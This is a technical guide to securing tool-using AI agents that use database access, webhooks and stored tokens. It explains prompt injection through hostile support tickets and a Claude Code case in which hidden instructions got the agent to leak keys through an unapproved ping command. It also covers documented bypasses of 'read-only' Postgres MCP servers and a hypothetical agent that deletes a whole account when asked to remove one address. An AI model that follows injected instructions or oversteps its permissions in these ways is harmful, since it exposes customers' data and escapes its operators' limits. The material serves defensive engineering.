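# Guardrails for tool-using AI agents: database access, webhooks and stored credentials

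## How an AI agent reaches databases, inbound events and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a function that searches a database or sends an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and sort incoming requests. To do these jobs, an agent needs an account on a database, a signal that there is work to do, and a stored key or token that other services accept. Most of the controls that limit this access are older than language models.

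An online shop might use an AI agent to answer support tickets. When a customer opens a ticket, the help desk notifies the shop's server with a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another when an event happens. The request starts the agent, which looks up the customer's orders in a database and uses a stored token to post a reply. The shop is invented, but the details below follow Zendesk's help-desk software because Zendesk documents both the webhook and the token.

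### One ticket, from webhook to reply

A customer named Maria writes to a shop that the kettle she ordered two weeks ago has not come. Zendesk then sends a request to the shop's server. According to Zendesk's *Anatomy of a webhook request*, it contains a payload with the event's data and headers with a signature and a timestamp. Before any model runs, the shop's code checks the signature and drops the request if it does not match. A valid signature shows that Zendesk sent the request, but it is not a check on Maria's text, which arrives as she typed it.

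The code then builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the ticket, and descriptions of two tools, `get_orders` and `post_reply`. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. This request has no effect on any database by itself, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The application controls what runs, so it can also refuse a request. Triton AI's *Tool calling*, a developer guide from the University of California San Diego, has the heading "The model does not authorize an action" and tells developers to check every argument and the user's permission before running anything.

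(There is an exception. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and results usually reach the model before the application sees them. The application can switch such a tool on or off but does not execute the individual calls.)

In a careless version of `get_orders`, the model fills in the customer number, which determines whose orders come back. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model supply arguments that the code already has, and gives the example of a refund function with no order number among its parameters. OpenAI presents this as a way to take work off the model, but it is also a security control. If the shop's code takes Maria's customer number from the webhook's data, text in the ticket can't change it, though the number is only as reliable as the help desk's identification of the sender.

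The code now queries the database under a database role, an account with its own permissions. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has separate permissions for reading, inserting, updating and deleting, so the shop can let this role read the orders table and do nothing else. The database applies that limit to every statement, whether a model, a person or a script wrote it. But the agent serves every customer through this one role, so the role can read all of their orders. To return only Maria's rows, either the code has to filter for them in its query, or the shop has to use row-level security, which is a set of database rules for which rows a role or user may see or change.

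The rows go back to the model as text. The model then produces a second tool call, to `post_reply`, with a message about the delayed kettle. The code adds the stored token, which the model never needs to receive, and sends the request to Zendesk. The shop should keep the token encrypted in its storage.

How much that token can do depends on its type. Zendesk's *Migrating from API tokens to OAuth access tokens* says that its older API tokens never expire and that nobody can restrict them to particular functions. Zendesk also warns that such a token can impersonate anyone in the account, including administrators. The company stopped issuing them in October 2026 and will deactivate the rest on 30 April 2027. The replacement, an OAuth access token, lasts 30 minutes by default and has scopes, which state what kinds of data it can read or write. If an agent tries to change a ticket using a token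 that has only the scope for reading tickets, Zendesk's server refuses the request.

Scopes still leave two gaps. A developer who forgets to specify one gets a token with full read and write access. Scopes also apply to all tickets rather than individual ones, so a token that can answer Maria's ticket can generally answer other people's too. The shop's code therefore has to set the ticket number itself, as it did with the customer number.

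During the run, the model produced only two tool calls and some closing text. The shop's code, the database and Zendesk did all the checks.

### When the tools come from an MCP server

In the simplest build, both tools are functions inside the shop's own application. Many companies instead get tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

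The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The support agent has no such person, because a webhook can start it at any hour and there would be little point in having it if someone had to approve each order lookup. The shop also cannot rely on a server's description of a tool as harmless, because the specification requires clients to treat such annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

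That leaves the access control inside the server, which somebody has to write properly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise notes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the protocol alone guarantees little, so the security of its permission controls depends on how carefully developers implement them.

### Untrusted text and prompt injection

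Maria's ticket was harmless, but anyone who can open a ticket can write anything in it. Ticket text is therefore untrusted input, meaning data that someone outside the shop's control could have written. Suppose a ticket contains, after the complaint, a paragraph telling the agent to collect other customers' orders and include them in the reply. If the model does this, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which text that a model reads gets it to follow an outsider's instructions.

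The name recalls SQL injection, an old web flaw in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the query's text in advance and sending the values separately. This works because a database engine treats commands and values differently. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of one, from all the text so far, including both the shop's instructions and the stranger's paragraph.

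Developers can train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, mark the untrusted part of a prompt, or run a detector over incoming text. David C expects these measures to lower the odds of a successful attack but doubts that anything will remove the problem entirely. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially suspect because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

### The confused deputy

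David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 memoir about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the user did not, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

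Hardy considers the obvious patches and finds that none holds up. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from its installation, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who wanted output in a file would then have to give the compiler the right to write to that file along with its identity.

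The support agent is in the compiler's position. It can read all the orders and answer all the tickets, while the stranger who writes a ticket can do neither. Setting the customer number in code is a rough version of Hardy's remedy, because the model then cannot designate anyone else's orders. The MCP specification gives related advice for servers that provide the model with an identifier for, say, a shopping basket. If the server authenticates its callers, the identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization every time it receives the identifier.

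Programmers could repair Tymshare's system, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that whoever wrote the ticket may end up directing the tools. It follows that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule David C credits to an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the shop, this means that an agent reading Maria's ticket can see only Maria's orders and write only to Maria. Someone who submits a hostile ticket can then get their own order history. They might also get a foolish reply, such as a promise of a refund nobody approved, since permissions control where a message can go but not what it promises.

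### Harm without an attacker

Agents also do damage with no outsider involved. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent may carry out a benign request in a way the user did not intend. Suppose Maria asks the shop to remove an old delivery address, and an agent with permission to delete records removes her whole account. Neither a detector for hostile text nor a webhook signature check would prevent this, because the request is genuine and contains nothing hostile.

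An agent whose database role lacks delete permission can't use that role to delete data, either by mistake or because of instructions in a malicious ticket. This is a good reason to settle permissions before putting much effort into detecting attacks.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop should probably also instruct the agent in the prompt to look up only the customer who opened the ticket, since this will make ordinary errors rarer. But the model may not follow the instruction.

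*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why security engineers are uneasy about relying on a model to follow rules. Traditional protections rest on components that behave the same way every time, whereas a rule written in a prompt or trained into the model holds with some probability that varies with the input. The paper describes a hypothetical guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time and notes that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each hostile ticket has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred tickets give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. Real attackers may need fewer, since they can learn from each failure.

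*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested seven language models in a deliberately vulnerable web application, using five attack scenarios. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. The underlying weakness was usually a conventional flaw in the surrounding software, which the attacker reached through the model. A shop that relies on its model to resist such attacks would have to test again whenever it changes models, whereas limits on the agent's database permissions apply whichever model it uses.

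Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven real attacks on agents and their tools, and find a breach of least privilege in six.

Applying the rule to agents can be hard. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a developer tells to comment on one issue in a software project, and then to summarise it. Only the first task needs permission to write, and nobody knew either task in advance. A general-purpose assistant constantly has this problem. The support agent mostly avoids it because its job is the same for every ticket, so the shop can set the permissions when it builds the agent. The Frontier Model Forum is less sure that hard limits are enough on their own, because limits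 tight enough to be safe may leave an agent that is not very useful. It suggests adding classifiers that flag likely attacks. That seems right for the general-purpose assistant, but there is a strong case for starting with hard limits for the support agent.

Enforced limits also fail, generally because someone set them incorrectly. One of the eleven attacks was on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Software outside the model required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake `ping`, a network diagnostic that could also carry data out, ran without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore get the agent to leak secret keys. Christodorescu and colleagues propose restricting such commands to trusted or user-approved domains.

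### Three boundaries

An agent like the shop's can be limited at three boundaries. At the database, the role's permissions and the form of the queries determine which records the agent can read or change. At the inbound event, code controls which requests may start the agent and how much authority it has while it handles a stranger's text. At the credential, the limits are who can read the stored token, what it permits, and how long it lasts. Analyzing a failure at any of these boundaries means finding where, if anywhere, software outside the model enforced the limit and what could get around it.

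## Three Postgres tools for agents whose read-only mode failed

The support agent's `get_orders` tool runs one query that the shop's programmers wrote. Customers also ask questions nobody planned for, such as whether any order in the past year went to an old address. To let the agent answer these, a developer can give it a tool that runs any SQL query the model writes. Several MCP servers offer such a tool for Postgres, usually with a read-only mode to keep a bad query from changing data.

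Read-only mode is often just part of the MCP server's code, and the database role the server uses may well have permission to write. Anthropic, AWS Labs (which publishes open-source tools from Amazon's cloud business) and Crystal DBA each built the mode differently, and researchers got past all three versions.

### Anthropic's server: a transaction that the query could end

Anthropic released its reference (sample) Postgres server in November 2024. For each query, the server took a connection from a pool of open ones and started a read-only transaction, a group of statements in which PostgreSQL refuses most writes, including deleting a table. It ran the model's query, ended the transaction with a rollback, which undoes any changes, and returned the connection to the pool.

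This protection lasted only as long as the transaction, which the query itself could end. The server sent the model's text to PostgreSQL through a driver function that accepts several statements in one string. Whoever controlled the text could close the transaction with one statement and change data with the next, and the server's later rollback would not undo the change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a chatbot user could delete every table with one message.

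Datadog classes the flaw as SQL injection. The term fits even though the server was built to run SQL from outside, because it was supposed to run only queries inside the transaction and it also ran commands that controlled the transaction.

Datadog recommends connecting with a role that has restricted permissions. This would have saved the tables, but it would not have prevented a second problem, which comes from reusing connections. A rollback normally undoes changes to a connection's settings, such as the longest time a statement may run, but not if the query has already ended the transaction. Datadog used this to set the time limit on a connection to one millisecond. Every later query on that connection that needed longer failed, including queries from other users, until the connection had been idle for ten seconds and the pool discarded it.

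Datadog's patch sends the model's query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one statement at a time. It also closes the connection after every call, so the next user starts with fresh settings. This takes some time, but it is worth doing because certain locks survive even a successful rollback. The patch does not turn the model's SQL into a parameterised query, because the model still writes all of the text.

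A later Postgres server, listed in the MCP server directory Glama, uses the same one-statement rule and has an automated test to confirm that the database rejects a second statement. According to Node.js Security, the database company Xata had the vulnerable pattern in its agent, and its maintainers removed the code.

Anthropic's server had the flaw from its first release on 19 November 2024. A researcher unconnected with Datadog reported it eight days later through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent its own with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, Datadog offered the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, and Zed released a fixed version that day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day, along with others it considered unready for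 production.

The correction did not reach people who installed the published package. When Datadog's article appeared on 21 August 2025, the package registry npm and the image registry Docker Hub still offered the vulnerable version. Anthropic had marked the server as deprecated six weeks earlier, but the npm package still had about 21,000 downloads a week and the Docker image about 1,000. Automated builds can download a package many times, so there may have been far fewer than 21,000 installations, but people were clearly still using the server.

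### AWS Labs' server: a list of forbidden SQL

The AWS Labs server checked each query against a denylist, a list of forbidden commands and functions, and rejected any match. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), named after the vulnerability's public identifier, reports that a query could change data despite the read-only mode because the list was incomplete.

HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a write-up of the flaw, identifies a function that was missing from the list. Like PostgreSQL's SET command, the function changes a session's settings, but it can be called from inside an ordinary query. These settings include whether the session's transactions are read-only.

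According to AWS, an attacker without a database login could exploit the server by placing SQL in material that it would process during an authenticated user's session. For a support agent, this material could be a ticket.

AWS disclosed a worse gap five days later, on 9 September 2026. PostgreSQL's COPY command moves data in and out of tables, and one form passes the data to a program on the database's host. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) explains that the server allowed this form in its default read-only mode, so an attacker might run operating-system commands on that host. The risk applied only to customer-managed PostgreSQL installations, and only if the server's database role was a superuser, which is exempt from permission checks, or had the right to run programs.

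A read-only transaction would not have protected against that second flaw, because it restricts only what happens to the tables. PostgreSQL counts copying data out of a table to a program as a read, whatever that program then does on the machine.

Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. HOL dates it to 25 June 2026, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so users who updated promptly had the fix before the flaws became public. AWS notes that anyone who had copied the code into another project still had to apply the changes there.

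A denylist of SQL has much the same weakness as a list of forbidden phrases in a prompt, because SQL often offers several ways to get the same result. Extensions can also add functions to a PostgreSQL database after the list is written. AWS had similar trouble with its servers for other databases. In its MySQL server, comments inside a statement could hide it from the read-only check. DocumentDB receives queries as a series of processing stages, and AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) concerns a DocumentDB server whose check missed two stages that can write.

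Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, describes a flaw that combines the AWS and Anthropic faults in a single product, ProxySQL, which sits between applications and MySQL databases. ProxySQL's read-only tool checked the input against a weak denylist, then ran it on a connection that accepted several statements at once, so a harmful statement could follow a harmless one.

AWS's MySQL bulletin, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

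### Postgres MCP Pro: a parser and a list of permitted functions

Crystal DBA's Postgres MCP Pro is more carefully designed. Its restricted mode parses each query into a syntax tree, which identifies parts such as tables, conditions and function calls. The server allows only the element types and function names on its lists of permitted ones. It also runs the query in a read-only transaction.

An allowlist like this usually fails more safely than a denylist, because if its author forgets an entry, the server refuses a harmless query and users report the problem. A February 2026 code review, *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, found that Postgres MCP Pro was the only server it examined that used a full parser, and recommended it to developers as a model of the correct architecture.

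Four months later, a researcher found that Postgres MCP Pro checked function names in most of a query but not in the FROM clause, which normally lists the tables to read. The parser represents a function there as a different type of element. The server permitted that type but didn't compare the function's name with the allowlist, so a query could call a function that wasn't on it.

The report on GitHub describes a test of version 0.3.0 against PostgreSQL 16. The server blocked a function that reads files from the database's host when a query called it in the usual place, but allowed it in the FROM clause. An attacker might therefore obtain configuration files or keys from the machine. Attempts to write still failed, but the read-only transaction did not prevent this because reading a file is not a write. As with the second AWS flaw, the role needed excessive rights, in this case superuser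 status or permission to read server files. The report calls a superuser connection "the common default".

The proposed fix is to check function names in the FROM clause as well, and to run the server under a role that cannot read files in case the parser has another gap. The researcher's email to Crystal DBA bounced and the project had not enabled private security reports, so the researcher reported the flaw publicly. Forkast, a news site, dates the report to 6 June 2026. In early September, it found that a fix was waiting for the maintainers to accept it and that there had been no release since 0.3.0, so the flaw seems to remain open. CVE-2026-85620 was published on 4 September. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with the discovery and rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10.

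OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), a tracking page, still listed no fixed version as of 3 December. It also had no record of exploitation, though OffSeq cautions that a lack of evidence does not mean safety. A company that uses Postgres MCP Pro should probably treat the flaw as unrepaired and revoke the file permission from the tool's database role now.

A parser can also fail by interpreting a query differently from the database. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-17351* describes a tool that checked queries with `sqlparse`, a Python library, and then ran them in a read-only transaction. The library and PostgreSQL had different rules for where some quoted text ends, so the tool could accept a query as one harmless statement when PostgreSQL would run it as several. This reopened a flaw that the tool's developers had already fixed once. Postgres MCP Pro avoided this problem because its parser, `pglast`, is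 built on PostgreSQL's own parsing code, but it made a mistake in how it used the accurate parse tree.

### How common the fault is

In *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a talk given in German in September, Hildebrand (2026) reports on tests of 19 SQL servers advertised as read-only. He found vulnerabilities in 18 of them, each within half an hour. One possible consequence he gives is that someone could use a customer-service chatbot to change product prices or users' passwords.

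In July, Hildebrand had published a series about 14 vulnerable servers. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarises it and divides the failures into three patterns:

- denylists with missing entries
- checks that overlooked a second statement, or a write inside a more complicated query
- tool arguments that the server pasted straight into its SQL

At least one attack on PostgreSQL ran code on the host. The official server for MariaDB, another database, was also among the 14. (Vivek dates Datadog's article to April 2026, but it appeared in August 2025.) Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative to these servers, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but Datadog and AWS reached much the same conclusion about their own cases.

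OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a weak check in ExecuteAutomation's database server. The server tested whether the text began with SELECT, but its driver, like the one in Anthropic's server, accepted further statements after the first.

Akamai, a cloud and security company, searched more widely. Its researchers built an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and gave details of flaws in three that connect to databases:

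- The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, validated the query but not a separate argument with the database's name, which it placed in front of the query. SQL in that argument reached the database unchecked. Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after hearing of the problem.
- StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, required no login over HTTP and checked only that a query began with SELECT. Anyone who could reach the server could query any table. StarTree added a login option, which makes the flaw less severe, but the weak check remained.
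- A server for Alibaba's managed database service gave descriptions of tables to anyone who could connect. Alibaba decided not to change it.

Hildebrand's figure of 18 out of 19 servers can't be compared directly with Akamai's three out of 300, because Hildebrand tested only servers that promised read-only SQL, while Akamai reviewed official servers in general. Akamai also presents its three as samples of a broader problem, not as a total. Neither figure is a failure rate for MCP servers as a whole, but Hildebrand's does make it unwise to rely on a read-only mode that nobody has tested.

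### A database role for the support agent

The database role limited what an attacker could do through any of the three Postgres servers. If the role had no write permission, the agent could not have changed the tables, even if an attacker ended Anthropic's transaction or evaded AWS's denylist. The file and program attacks required rights that a support agent does not need. AWS calls a dedicated, minimal role "the strongest control" in both of its PostgreSQL bulletins.

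AWS advises against connecting as a superuser or as the main administrator of a hosted database. Such accounts can bypass row-level security, read stored credentials and terminate other people's sessions. For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends permission to connect, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables and other objects) and run SELECT in them. The shop can restrict access further by granting SELECT only on a single view, a stored query that behaves like a table.

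An administrator could set this up as follows, using a database called `shop`:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN
  NOSUPERUSER NOCREATEDB NOCREATEROLE
  NOREPLICATION NOBYPASSRLS
  CONNECTION LIMIT 5;

REVOKE CONNECT, TEMPORARY ON DATABASE shop FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO support_agent;

CREATE SCHEMA agent_views;
CREATE VIEW agent_views.orders AS
  SELECT order_id, customer_id, item, ordered_on, status, due_on
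  FROM public.orders;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_views TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_views.orders TO support_agent;
```

The first statement creates a role with no administrative powers and at most five connections. PostgreSQL lets every role connect to a database and create temporary tables in it by default, through a pseudo-role called PUBLIC. The second statement revokes both permissions, so the shop's other applications then need their own grants to connect. The administrator should also revoke these permissions from PUBLIC on any other database on the server.

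The view contains only the columns the agent needs. It leaves out payment details, for instance, even if they are in the same table. By default, PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, so `support_agent` needs no access to the table. This is a drawback if the shop relies on row-level security, because PostgreSQL applies those rules to the view's owner and not to the agent. In PostgreSQL 15 and later, the `security_invoker` option applies them to the role running the query, but that role must then have permission to read the table.

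The rights to read files, write files and run programs on the host come with membership of certain built-in roles. An administrator can list every role that the agent belongs to:

```sql
SELECT rolname
FROM pg_roles
WHERE pg_has_role('support_agent', oid, 'MEMBER');
```

The result should be one row, `support_agent` itself. If somebody has made the role a superuser, the query returns every role on the server.

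Some default settings are also useful:

```sql
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s';
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET temp_file_limit = '200MB';
```

New sessions under this role begin in read-only mode. PostgreSQL cancels a statement after five seconds and closes a session that leaves a transaction open and idle for ten seconds. The last setting limits the disk space a session can use for temporary files, for example during a large sort. These numbers are starting points, and the shop should adjust them to its normal queries.

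The checks in the MCP server are still useful. A parser can reject a bad query early with an explanation that the model can act on, and AWS recommends keeping its denylist in addition to the role. But the role should be restricted enough that a mistake in the parser does little harm.

### What the role leaves open

The role can still read every order in the view. With `get_orders`, the shop's code set the customer number, but a model that writes its own SQL can query anyone's orders and include them in a reply to someone outside the shop.

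#### Functions that run with their owner's rights

PostgreSQL functions normally run with the permissions of whoever calls them, but a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions. According to the February code review, these functions remain a gap even with a good parser.

Suppose the shop's website lets customers cancel orders. The website's database role cannot change the orders table, so a programmer wrote `cancel_order`, a SECURITY DEFINER function, which makes the change with its owner's permissions. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default. The support agent could therefore cancel orders by calling the function in a SELECT query, even though its own role cannot change any rows. A read-only transaction would block the write, but only while it remained in force.

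To close this gap, the administrator can withdraw the default permission from existing functions and from those the shop's programmers create later under their role, here `shop_owner`:

```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;

ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON ROUTINES FROM PUBLIC;
```

The website's role then needs an explicit grant for `cancel_order`. Functions may also exist in other schemas, and extensions may have installed some, so it is worth listing the SECURITY DEFINER functions that the agent can still execute:

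```sql
SELECT oid::regprocedure
FROM pg_proc
WHERE prosecdef
  AND has_function_privilege('support_agent', oid, 'EXECUTE');
```

Somebody should read the code of each function on the list, since its name may not reveal what it can change.

#### Settings that a query can change

Three of the four settings above are only defaults. A session can switch off read-only mode or lengthen its own timeouts, and PostgreSQL has no way to stop a role from doing so. An ordinary role cannot change `temp_file_limit`, its connection limit (which is part of the role itself) or its permissions on tables. Read-only mode therefore protects well against accidents but poorly against SQL that an attacker has influenced.

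This also affects a common way of separating customers, in which the application stores the current customer's number in a session setting and a row-level security rule compares each row with that number. Vivek recommends `SET LOCAL`, which makes the setting expire at the end of the transaction, because a plain `SET` can persist on a pooled connection and expose one customer's rows to the next customer. That is sound advice if the application writes the SQL, but a query written by the model may be able to change the customer number and read another customer's rows. The shop would do better to give the model fixed queries for anything that concerns an individual customer.

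#### Read replicas

A read replica is a copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the main one. PostgreSQL rejects ordinary writes on a replica regardless of the role's permissions, and a query cannot override this by changing a setting. If the support agent connects only to a replica, `cancel_order` fails even if the administrator forgot to revoke the permission.

The replica does not protect the data from being read, and it has the same roles as the main database. A superuser on a replica can still read files and run programs on that machine, so the shop needs the restricted role there too. A replica may also lag slightly behind, so if Maria changes her order and asks about it a moment later, the agent may see the old version.

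#### Costly queries

A query can stay within its permissions and still overload the database. In a table of a million orders, comparing each order with every other one means processing about a trillion pairs. A model could easily write such a query by accident, by leaving out the condition that links two tables. Running it on the main database would take resources away from customers' payments, which is another reason to use a replica.

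Row caps limit how much data reaches the model. They do not solve this problem, because the query might return only a single number after all that work. A MariaDB tool has defaults of 1,000 rows and 30 seconds, according to its listing on Socket, a software security site. PostgreSQL has no row cap for roles, so the tool has to enforce one. Vivek suggests adding a limit to queries that lack one, but a query may already contain a limit of a million. Fetching rows in batches and stopping at the tool's own maximum is safer. Even this approach needs testing. pgEdge, which makes a Postgres MCP server, closed two gaps in its tool's row limit in August 2026.

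The tool should also time queries itself and send PostgreSQL a cancellation over a separate connection when one reaches the limit, so that a query cannot extend the limit by changing `statement_timeout`. An agent that keeps retrying a cancelled query can still put a heavy load on the database for five seconds per attempt, so the tool should limit the number of calls in each run.

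## Google's and Microsoft's database tools: fixed queries with typed parameters

To keep the support agent from reading other customers' orders, the shop's programmers can write the SQL queries in advance and let the model only choose a query and supply values, such as an item's name. Google and Microsoft both publish free MCP servers that replace model-written SQL with prepared operations, though they leave different amounts of choice to the model.

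### How a parameterised query works

Suppose Maria's ticket says that her Baker's Choice kettle has not come. The shop's code knows her customer number, C4182, and the model takes the item's name from the ticket. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting both values into its text:

```sql
SELECT order_id, item, status, due_on
FROM agent_views.orders
WHERE customer_id = 'C4182'
  AND item = 'Baker's Choice kettle';
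```

In SQL, apostrophes mark where text begins and ends. PostgreSQL therefore reads the item's name as `Baker` and tries to parse the rest as part of the command, which here causes only a syntax error. But someone who controls the item's name could add a condition after the apostrophe that cancels the one on the customer number. The query would then return everyone's orders, even under the restricted role.

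A parameterised query has numbered placeholders instead of the values:

```sql
SELECT order_id, item, status, due_on
FROM agent_views.orders
WHERE customer_id = $1
  AND item = $2;
```

The code sends this text to PostgreSQL first. PostgreSQL parses it, which fixes the view the query reads, the columns it returns and its two conditions. The code then sends `C4182` and `Baker's Choice kettle` separately, a step called binding. PostgreSQL compares the whole second value, including the apostrophe, with the names in the item column and finds Maria's kettle. If the value contained SQL, PostgreSQL would search for an item with that text as its name and find nothing.

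(Some database drivers only imitate binding. They escape the special characters in each value and paste it into the text, which is safe as long as the escaping is right.)

Binding does not check that a value is the right one. If the model supplied the customer number and a hostile ticket caused it to send C4183, this query would return another customer's orders. Binding also doesn't help much if the model writes the query itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider prepared statements necessary but insufficient in that case, and recommend adding read-only roles and checks on the parsed query.

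### Table and column names

Placeholders can stand only for values, because PostgreSQL needs table and column names to parse the query. Suppose the shop lets the model choose which column to sort the orders by. If the programmer binds the column's name to a placeholder, PostgreSQL treats it as a constant, so every row has the same sort key and the order is arbitrary. Pasting the name into the query text makes the sort work but brings back the injection problem.

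An allowlist solves this:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {
    "order date": "ordered_on",
    "delivery date": "due_on",
}
column = SORT_COLUMNS[model_choice]
```

Python raises an error if the model's choice is not on the list. The name that goes into the query always comes from the programmer's code, so pasting it is safe.

### Google's MCP Toolbox

Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026) describes an open-source server that programmers can start with ready-made tools, including `execute_sql`, to explore a database. For agents in production, they can define custom tools with their own SQL. Google calls it "highly dangerous" to let a model run arbitrary queries in production.

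A custom tool for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
kind: tool
name: find_my_order
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-replica
statement: |
  SELECT order_id, item, status, due_on
  FROM agent_views.orders
  WHERE customer_id = $1
    AND item = $2
  LIMIT 10
description: Finds the customer's orders for one item.
parameters:
  - name: customer_id
    type: string
    description: Filled from the customer's login
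    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: sub
  - name: item
    type: string
    description: The item's name
```

According to Google's *postgres-sql*, the server runs the query as a prepared statement and fills the placeholders in the order the parameters appear. The model can choose the parameter values but cannot alter the query.

Each parameter has a type, such as string, integer or boolean, and the server can apply further, optional limits. *Tools*, a page of the Toolbox documentation, lists minimum and maximum values for numbers, and allowed or excluded values, including patterns. In Google's flight-search example, the model can read in the description that an airline code has two letters, but the parameter is a plain string and would accept text of any length. The shop can't restrict item names much, but if it adds a tool that takes an order number, it should specify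 the number's format.

Rejected values are also worth logging. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early.

The Toolbox handles table and column names with template parameters, which it inserts into the SQL before preparing the statement. Google warns in *Tools* that these parameters are prone to SQL injection and advises developers to always restrict them to allowed values. The server doesn't enforce this, so a `postgres-sql` tool is not necessarily safe from injection, and someone has to check its definition for template parameters.

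#### Where the customer number comes from

The customer number in the shop's tool is what Google calls an authenticated parameter. When a customer logs in, the login service issues an ID token, a signed record of who they are. The application sends this token in its request headers, and the Toolbox reads the customer number from the token's `sub` field, assuming the shop's login service puts it there. The model cannot supply a different number. A developer can also require a valid login to use a particular tool.

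This works for a chat window on the shop's website, where Maria has logged in, but not for the ticket agent, because a webhook starts the run and Maria has no login session. For such cases Google also offers bound parameters, whose values come from the application instead of the model. The shop's code can take the customer number from the webhook's data and bind it before the model sees the tool. The Toolbox then has to rely on the application to supply the right number, whereas it can verify an ID token itself.

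Google Cloud's *Use parameterized views in agentic applications* describes a similar arrangement for Bigtable, another Google database. The application authenticates the user and stores the user's ID and their organisation's ID in the session. The tools use these IDs to filter the data without exposing the IDs to the model.

Not all of Google's database tools use fixed queries. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool for its Cloud SQL service that accepts any SQL, including several statements in one call. Even the Toolbox has a startup option that loads the ready-made tools. A company that wants fixed queries therefore needs to check which tools its agent has.

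### Microsoft's SQL MCP Server

Microsoft's server is part of Data API builder, a program that gives applications access to a database through a web interface. Its configuration file lists the tables, views and stored procedures (programs kept in the database) that it exposes, each of which is called an entity. For each entity, the file states which roles may read, create, update or delete records and which fields each role can see. These roles belong to Data API builder and are separate from the database role it uses to connect.

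Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) lists seven tools, which stay the same however large the database is:

- `describe_entities` tells the agent which entities and operations are available.
- `read_records` and `aggregate_records` retrieve records and calculate totals.
- `create_record`, `update_record` and `delete_record` change data.
- `execute_entity` runs a stored procedure.

To find Maria's kettle, the model would call `read_records` with the orders entity and filter conditions. Data API builder checks the role's permissions and then builds the SQL itself.

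Microsoft deliberately chose not to have a model translate questions into SQL. It argues that a model can produce different queries from the same question, and that the complicated queries users most want are the most likely to contain subtle errors. Data API builder always turns the same request into the same SQL, so programmers can test it. But Microsoft overstates the benefit when it writes that this "removes the risk" of generated SQL. The model still chooses the entity and the conditions, so a well-formed query can still answer the wrong question.

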